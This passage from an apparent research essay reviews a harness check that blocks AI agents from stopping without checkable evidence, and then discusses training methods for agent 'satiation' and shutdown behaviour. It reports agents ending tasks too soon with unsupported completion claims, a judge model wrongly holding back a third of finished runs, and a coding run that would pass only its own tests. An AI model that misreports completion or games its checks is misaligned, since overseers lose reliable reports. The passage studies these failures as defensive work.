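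*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination, in which the harness rejects an agent's claim to have finished unless the agent supplies evidence that an ordinary program can check. Suppose a user asks how much a shop's sales rose between March and April. The agent must give its answer, cite the tool results that contain the two monthly figures, and state that it subtracted one from the other. The program checks that both results exist, that the tool calls succeeded, and that the figures are for the right shop and months, then repeats the subtraction. If any check fails, the agent gets the reasons and has to continue.

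Liu first tested the program on 288 records of work with a deliberate fault, such as a missing answer or data about the wrong item. It accepted none as complete, while an existing stopping check accepted 252. Liu designed the faults to match the program's checks, so the comparison favours the program. The individual checks still matter, because without the recalculation step the program accepted all 36 records in which Liu had altered the answer after the agent retrieved the data.

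In the main test, agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash started either from a finished task or from an unfinished one:

| System that decides whether the agent may stop | Unfinished runs ended too soon without support | Finished runs wrongly held back | All runs completed with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
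| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The language model judge seems to have prevented some premature endings by being more reluctant to let agents stop at all, since it also kept about a third of the finished runs from ending. Liu's program distinguished finished runs from unfinished ones. But agents that were kept from stopping early usually didn't go on to complete the task. The totals imply that agents completed 31 of the 66 unfinished tasks under Liu's system and 26 under the existing controller. The other 35 runs under Liu's system ended without an accepted claim of completion.

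Each run took on average about 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens than under the existing controller, which added about a quarter of a cent to its cost. The larger problem is that the program checks only the requirements it has been given. If the requirements for a coding job had included only the agent's own tests, the run with 34,212 passes would have met them. A faulty record of the tool results could also make the check wrong. Liu accepts this, and claims only that the evidence supports the answer if the requirements and the record are sound. That is useful for questions with a calculable answer, but such requirements are hard to write for a request like "make this report clearer".

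A strict check could also keep an agent working on an impossible task. Liu therefore gives stuck agents a separate way to end, and a failed check only prevents the task from being marked complete. Without that exit, the harness would prompt the agent to continue when it had good reason to stop, as in *Unfinished-Bench*.

### Which methods come close to satiation?

Evidence-Carrying Termination enforces the conditions for stopping but doesn't change the model. Agents running on the same model often stopped too soon under the existing controller.

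Neutrality and shutdown-seeking affect how an agent responds to shutdown, not whether it becomes sated. A neutral agent still pursues the best coin it can reach in the time it has. A shutdown-seeking agent can fully achieve its goal, but it is then no longer running, so it cannot be sated.

MONA removes one reason to prolong an episode. It could produce something like satiation if the overseer consistently preferred stopping over continuing once the job was done, and the model learned to recognise that point itself.

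Rewarding a safe stop on a broken task teaches a model to give up sensibly while its goal is still unmet, which isn't satiation. But developers could use the same kind of grader on tasks that someone has already finished, and reward the model for checking, finding nothing left to do and stopping. If they varied the tasks enough that length, format and wording didn't reveal which ones were finished, the model could earn this reward reliably only by basing its decision to stop on whether the goal was met. A program like Liu's could help the grader check whether it was. Of these methods, this would probably come closest to training satiation into a language model, although the model would still lack the internal need that homeostatic reward gives to an agent in a grid.
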